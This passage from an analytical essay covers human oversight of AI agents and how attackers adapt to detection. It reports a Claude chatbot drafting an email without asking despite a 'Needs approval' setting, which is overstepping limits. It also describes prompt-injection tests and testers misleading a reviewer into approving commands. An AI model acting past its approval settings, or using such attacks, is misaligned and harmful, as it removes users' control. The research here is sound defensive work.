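Anthropic tested whether people read permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its real text, though the command would never run. Anthropic also tested auto mode's checker on the same commands. The table is calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

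| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the checker did alone. The testers were less likely to refuse the commands that the checker missed (5%) than those it blocked (15%).

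About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it came early in a session, and about 5% caught it after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the drop, but the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic does not say in its account whether the command's position was random.

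The test environment could have biased the results either way. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which would make most people less careful, but they also knew they were being evaluated. The comparison with the checker is harder to trust, because Anthropic was testing its own product and did not report how often the checker wrongly blocked safe commands in this experiment. Without that figure, a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors a checker that often fails on ambiguous requests. In the AmPermBench tests described earlier, Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions.

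Still, the testers approved 86% of commands that Anthropic considered plainly dangerous, which is a very large gap for these objections to explain. Even if real programmers rejected such commands three times as often, they would approve more than half of them.

### Habits of approval

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Nearly all of the proposed actions are presumably fine, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. But if real users approved dangerous commands as often as the testers did, the ratio in the formula would be 0.86/0.97, and an approval would cut the odds that a command is dangerous by only about 11%.

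Programmers' own accounts are consistent with this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use agents at work and surveyed another 115. About 48% of those surveyed said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so respondents are probably less careful than they said. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

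Users do pay more attention when a request looks serious. In the same survey, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. A prompt therefore protects users best when they can see the danger at a glance, which may not be possible with a long shell command.

Frequent prompts can also lead people to switch the protection off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks already bypassed.

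People without a software background did much better in a different test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required. Participants who reviewed each action individually refused 60% of these and allowed 94% of the actions the task needed. They had only 18 prompts to read, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had far more reason to stay alert than a programmer whose prompts are almost all harmless.

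Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Of those asked to approve each action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it, and approving it arguably made it authorised. That is harder to argue for the 35% who let the agent read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

In another group, a model decided which actions to ask participants about. It flagged all seven overreach actions, but participants approved them 46% of the time. A monitor can therefore flag every bad action and still stop only about half if the user makes the final decision. Blocking all seven outright would also have stopped the phone call that most people were happy with.

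### Plans get more scrutiny than single actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission prompts. Users see a plan while they are still thinking about the task, and it describes the work in terms they can compare with what they wanted. A prompt to run one command comes in the middle of other work and may make sense only to someone who has followed every earlier step.

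The contrast shows that people engage with plans, but it does not show that they catch more dangers in them. Someone who rejects a plan may prefer a different design. People may also ask for plans mainly on difficult tasks, where there is more to disagree about. A fairer test would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others, then compare how many in each group noticed it.

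Approving a plan also doesn't protect the user from anything that changes afterwards. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming only at the end, because one early error can spoil everything that follows. This favours asking a few well-placed questions over asking dozens or just one.

### Confirming limits once

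A user could instead approve limits at the start and let software enforce them on every later action. Scope statements, covered in the previous section, do this for one task. She would then make one decision while she is fresh, which should use her attention better than asking her to make two hundred while she is busy.

Yan tested a version of this idea with a third group, who set standing rules before the simulated day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. This group stopped only 40% of the overreach, 20 percentage points less than those who approved each action. The main reason is that 114 of their 140 rules were "ask", which put off the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

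The participants who had set rules also approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. Perhaps having set rules made them feel safer, but the experiment cannot show this. It was a short simulation with no real money or data, and its four categories were very broad. A rule of "never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the agent was supposed to book, so "ask" was a sensible answer. Limits written for a particular task, such as "delete only my own files in the test environment," can leave much less to ask about later.

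Europe's payment rules already allow a form of one-time confirmation. A customer can use strong authentication to add someone to a list of trusted payees, and her bank may then skip the check on later payments to them. In 2024 these payments had a fraud rate of about 0.004% by value, compared with 0.001% for all credit transfers. The EBA and ECB do not say how the fraud happened, but criminals may persuade victims to add them to the list. One mistaken confirmation would then let the bank skip the check on every later payment to the criminal.

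An approval that lasts should therefore be easy to withdraw. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and some of the others were designed on the assumption that one decision would suit all future circumstances. The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, offered no way to withdraw access to a folder within the session in which it was granted. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from the request.

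Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely see or control. Wang and colleagues found in April 2026 that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval while the agent was working. That balance has probably shifted since then, because auto mode is now the default for most individual Claude Code users.

Software could also work out the limits from the user's earlier choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what influences people's permission decisions and built an assistant that predicts them. Yan suggests a more cautious version, in which the system detects repeated approvals and proposes a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For example, if the user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the system could offer to stop asking about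 that colleague but still ask about anyone new.

Both approaches treat past approvals as a record of what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and the testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands were not expressing a preference for them. Before proposing a rule, a system could give more weight to approvals from early in a session, or to those given after the user opened the details. It could also show her the most far-reaching action the rule would permit, such as sending that colleague her bank statements, and ask whether she would accept that too.

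## How attackers respond to detection

Most of the error rates in the earlier sections are for past or simulated attacks. Once a monitor starts blocking payments, criminals have a reason to change what they do, and the monitor's old error rates may no longer apply.

### Detection as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models detection as a game between a detector and an attacker. The detector first learns a rule from past cases, assuming nobody will react to it. The attacker then alters the features of each attack until the rule lets it through. Finally, the detector calculates which alterations the attacker would have chosen and changes its rule to account for them.

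Every alteration costs the attacker something. Let $x$ be the attack as it would naturally look, $x'$ a disguised version, and $W_i$ the cost of changing feature $i$. The attacker looks for the cheapest disguise that scores no higher than the threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_{x'}\sum_i W_i(x_i,x'_i)\quad\text{such that}\quad \text{score}(x')\le\tau$$

The attacker uses this disguise only if it costs less than getting through is worth.

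Retraining on recent data helps a monitor keep up with customers' changing habits. Dalvi and colleagues argue that retraining is not enough against an attacker, who changes behavior in response to the monitor's rule.

One test used 2,412 genuine emails and 481 spam messages. An ordinary spam filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When a simulated spammer added up to 20 harmless words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter adjusted for the added words missed only 93. A spammer who could only replace words with synonyms got 408 messages past the ordinary filter, and the adjusted filter still missed 164 of those.

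The adjusted filter had an unrealistic advantage because it was built with exact information about how much each change hurt the spammer and how the spammer would choose. A bank has to guess both about its attackers. The spammer also did not expect the filter to adjust. The drop from 481 misses to 93 is therefore closer to a best case than a forecast.

### What a signal is worth when thieves can copy it

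Suppose a thief has a bank customer's password. The bank scores each login by multiplying one factor per signal, as in the LinkedIn formula, and challenges any login that scores above 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Signal | Factor if unfamiliar | Factor if familiar | Cost of forging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 5 | 0.5 | £1 |
| Browser | 4 | 0.2 | £4 |
| Typing rhythm | 3 | 0.3 | £30 |

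A thief who forges nothing scores 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. Forging only the browser, the best single choice, lowers the score to 3, which is still too high to get in. Forging both the country and the browser costs £5 and lowers the score to 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.3, so the bank lets the thief in. The other two pairs would also work, but they cost £31 and £34. If the account is worth £20 to the thief, it is worth spending £5 to get in.

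The bank then notices that most thieves seem to be in the right country with the right browser, so it stops treating either as reassuring and sets both familiar factors to 1. The same thief now scores 3 and would have to forge the typing rhythm as well, bringing the total cost to £35, which is more than the account is worth.

This improvement also means that more genuine customers face a challenge. A customer who types oddly one evening on her own laptop at home, perhaps because she has hurt her hand, used to score 0.3. She now scores 3 and is challenged.

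If the bank adds a signal and leaves its other factors and its threshold unchanged, a thief can keep the old disguise and forge the new signal as well. The signal therefore raises the cost of the cheapest disguise by at most the cost of forging it. If forging it costs £1, the signal adds at most £1 to the cost of an attack, even if it separated thieves from customers perfectly in last year's data.

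Signals that are easy to fake are still worth checking, because thieves would stop faking their country if the bank stopped checking it. Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar cycle when they repeated their game. The words the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer stopped using them, and they came to look harmless again. The filter's performance kept switching between two levels.

### The trade in stolen browser profiles

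Copying a particular customer's browser from scratch would rarely be worth the effort for a small account. Criminal markets reduced the effort by selling ready-made copies. These come from malware that collects a victim's saved passwords, details of the device, and the cookies websites use to recognise a returning browser.

*Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) studied an invite-only Russian market that offered about 262,000 of these profiles. Prices ranged from $0.70 to $96, and half of the profiles cost $5 or less. The market also supplied software that imitated the victim's browser and updated profiles when victims changed their passwords or settings.

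The prices suggest how much sellers valued each part of a profile. In Campobasso and Allodi's full statistical model, access to a cryptocurrency account added about $10 to a profile's price, and access to a money-transfer service added about $6. A set of device details taken directly from the victim's machine added only $0.55 to $1.31, depending on what else the model included. This is consistent with device details being cheap to forge. But list prices don't show how well a forgery works, and the researchers bought no profiles, for ethical reasons.

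Campobasso and Allodi (2023) returned to the same market for 161 days in 2021. In *Know Your Cybercriminal*, they estimate that it took in $540,000 to $715,000 over that time. They put sales at up to about 700 profiles a day, although their revenue estimate and the average sale price of $25.96 imply closer to 150. Buyers cared more about the wealth of the victim's country than about how many accounts a profile included. North American profiles made up 12% of those on offer but 35% of sales.

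A larger market, Genesis, had over 1.5 million listings when police from 17 countries shut it down in April 2023. Europol's *Takedown of notorious hacker marketplace selling your identity to criminals* (2023) reports that the listings covered more than two million identities. Britain's National Crime Agency counted about 80 million stolen credentials and digital fingerprints. According to Europol, buyers could get into accounts without setting off checks for a new location, browser or operating system.

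The trade continued after the closure. The security company Rapid7 found that profiles on another site, Russian Market, were typically listed at around $10 in the first half of 2025. *Tracking What Works* (2026) analysed 53,896 sets of stolen data observed that summer, which still included details of the victims' machines and browsing history.

Profiles like these mainly make a familiar device less reassuring. Suppose the usual country and browser appear together in 80% of a customer's own logins but only 1% of attacks. A match then divides the odds of an attack by 80. If thieves start using bought profiles in half of their attacks, a match divides the odds by only about 1.6. A mismatch loses less of its value as evidence, since it still multiplies the odds by about 2.5, down from about 5. The figure of one-half is only an illustration, because the market studies count profiles, not the attacks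 that used them.

The Telenor study found that to stop attackers who imitate a victim's device and location, a service has to challenge genuine customers more often. Such an attacker had to research each victim before these markets existed, but now a few dollars may be enough.

Division of labour probably makes evading detection even easier. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 373,000 posts and comments from fraud communities on Dread, a darknet forum. It divided fraud into six stages, such as obtaining stolen data, forging identities and laundering money, and found that 71.6% of the 50,761 users had written about only one. Many users posted briefly and never returned, so the figure may overstate how specialised criminals are. It is still consistent with a division of labour in which someone can rob an account without knowing how to imitate the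 victim's browser.

Defenders can respond with signals that are hard to copy. A Chrome feature called Device Bound Session Credentials ties a login session to a private key held in the computer's security hardware. Stolen cookies soon expire, and the website issues new ones only to a browser that can prove it has the key. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports a "significant reduction" in session theft but gives no figure. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) says the feature has been on by default since May for Google Workspace customers using Chrome on Windows. The feature protects people only after they have logged in, so websites still need a monitor for thieves who log in with a stolen password.

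### Movement from one kind of fraud to another

Criminals can also switch from one kind of fraud to another. UK Finance's figures show a large change in how losses to authorised payment scams are split between types of scam.

| Type of scam | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the bank or police | £90.9m | £137.3m | £78.9m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £77.5m | £57.3m | £36.9m |
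| Fake invoice or changed bank details | £68.8m | £56.7m | £50.3m | £41.3m |
| Impersonating a company's boss (CEO scam) | £4.8m | £12.7m | £11.6m | £5.6m |
| Purchase | £51.1m | £64.1m | £85.9m | £118.1m |
| Investment | £109.4m | £171.7m | £107.8m | £221.5m |
| Romance | £17.8m | £30.9m | £36.5m | £39.2m |
| Advance fee | £22.2m | £32.1m | £31.3m | £58.4m |

UK Finance describes 2025 losses to impersonation, invoice and CEO scams as record lows, and losses to the other four types of scam as record highs. The records go back only to 2020. CEO scam losses in 2025 were not a record low, because they were lower in 2020, but the 197 cases in 2025 were the fewest recorded.

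Payee-name checks and warnings work better when a payment is redirected than when the customer means to pay the fraudster, as the game would predict.

Even so, the figures do not show that the same criminals switched, because the result depends on the starting year. Between 2020 and 2025, losses to the first four types fell by £81 million and losses to the other four rose by £237 million, so switching could explain only about a third of the growth. The fall and the rise nearly match, at £145 million and £138 million, when measured from 2021, but that was the peak year for impersonation. Between 2021 and 2023, impersonation losses fell, and investment losses fell too, by more than a third.

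Customers may also be reporting more purchase scams, such as a £60 loss on concert tickets, because they have a better chance of a refund. The share of purchase-scam losses returned to victims rose from 62% in 2024 to 78% in 2025. But more reporting cannot explain most of the increase, because cases had already grown from about 84,000 in 2020 to 157,000 in 2023, before refunds became compulsory, and grew by only another 12% by 2025. Reporting delays matter more for investment scams, since some of the losses recorded for 2025 come from payments made years earlier.

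Compulsory refunds could also have changed criminals' behaviour by giving banks a reason to block more domestic payments. The rule does not cover international payments, where scam losses rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024 and £69.6 million in 2025. The rule applied for less than three months of 2024, so it only partly fits the timing of this rise. Banks may have tightened their checks before it took effect, or criminals may have had other reasons to move money abroad.

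*Adversarial classification* (2018), which builds on Dalvi's game, gives the example of card fraudsters who learn that large payments attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. In Britain, the average loss per card-fraud case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, while the number of cases reached a record 3.8 million. The average would also fall if criminals changed nothing and banks got better at stopping large payments. But criminals do seem to be trying more often or for more money. Attempted card fraud, including both what banks stopped and what they lost, rose by about 8% in 2025, while losses barely changed.

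### Attacking what the agent reads

When a customer uses an AI agent, a criminal can target the agent with a prompt injection and may not need to imitate or deceive the customer. Rewriting the injected text takes very little effort, and the same text may work on many customers because their agents run on the same model, whereas a telephone scammer has to persuade each victim separately.

In July 2026 the company Trajectory Labs tested how well coding agents resist such attacks. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results. The testers wrote 72 scenarios, which they kept from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

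| Agent | Permission checker | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 19.03% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Claude Code, average of recent Claude models | None | 0.09% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |

These results are much better evidence about the models than about the checkers. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a checker, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had far more attacks to stop, and it cut the number that succeeded by about 69%.

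Auto-review did much worse in Trajectory Labs' test than OpenAI's own test would suggest. Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that it denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving running malicious code, leaking secrets or uploading data. If it had done as well in Trajectory Labs' test, about 0.1% of attacks would have succeeded, not 5.83%. The tests differed in several ways, including in what they measured. OpenAI measured the reviewer's decisions on actions put in front of it, while Trajectory Labs measured whether the whole attack worked, including any harmful steps that never reached the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also warned that testers had misled Auto-review into approving commands and that it is not a guarantee.

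The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the test, so, as Anthropic points out, every tested model faced attacks designed for a different one. This could have biased the comparison either way. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on an OpenAI model, or Anthropic might have trained the successors to resist the kinds of attack that worked on Opus 4.7. The test did not include attacks tuned on the latest models, which a determined criminal would use.

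Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate for one model could be as high as about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent. If the ten runs of each scenario tended to turn out the same way, there were in effect only 72 attempts, and the rate could be as high as about 4%. The average over scenarios is also the success rate of an attacker who picks among them at random, but a real attacker would find the one that worked best and keep using it.

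The comparison between the two products has other limits. Both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Anthropic's account does not include the cost of developing the attacks or how often either checker blocked legitimate work during the test. Without those figures, readers cannot tell how much a criminal would have to spend to develop more effective attacks, or how much inconvenience users accept for the protection.

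Apollo Research's retest of auto mode, described earlier, gives a little more information about the drawbacks of strengthening a checker, although Anthropic does not say who paid for the retest. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but the strengthened checker also made some new mistakes. If the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 unseen attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 that the old one had caught. These new misses would offset roughly three in ten of the gains.

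The test covered one attack and one response. Anthropic does not describe Apollo studying the strengthened checker and designing new attacks against it. In Dalvi's experiment, too, the spam filter's first response restored nearly all of its original performance, but the spammer had not yet adapted again.

A defender can also reduce what an attacker earns, for example with the signed mandates described earlier. Suppose a planted text hijacks 5.83% of the agents that read it. If each hijacked agent can spend £5,000, the attacker earns about £290 per agent that reads the text. If an enforced mandate limits each agent to £100 in total, the attacker earns less than £6. Even that may not deter anyone, because planting the text costs so little.
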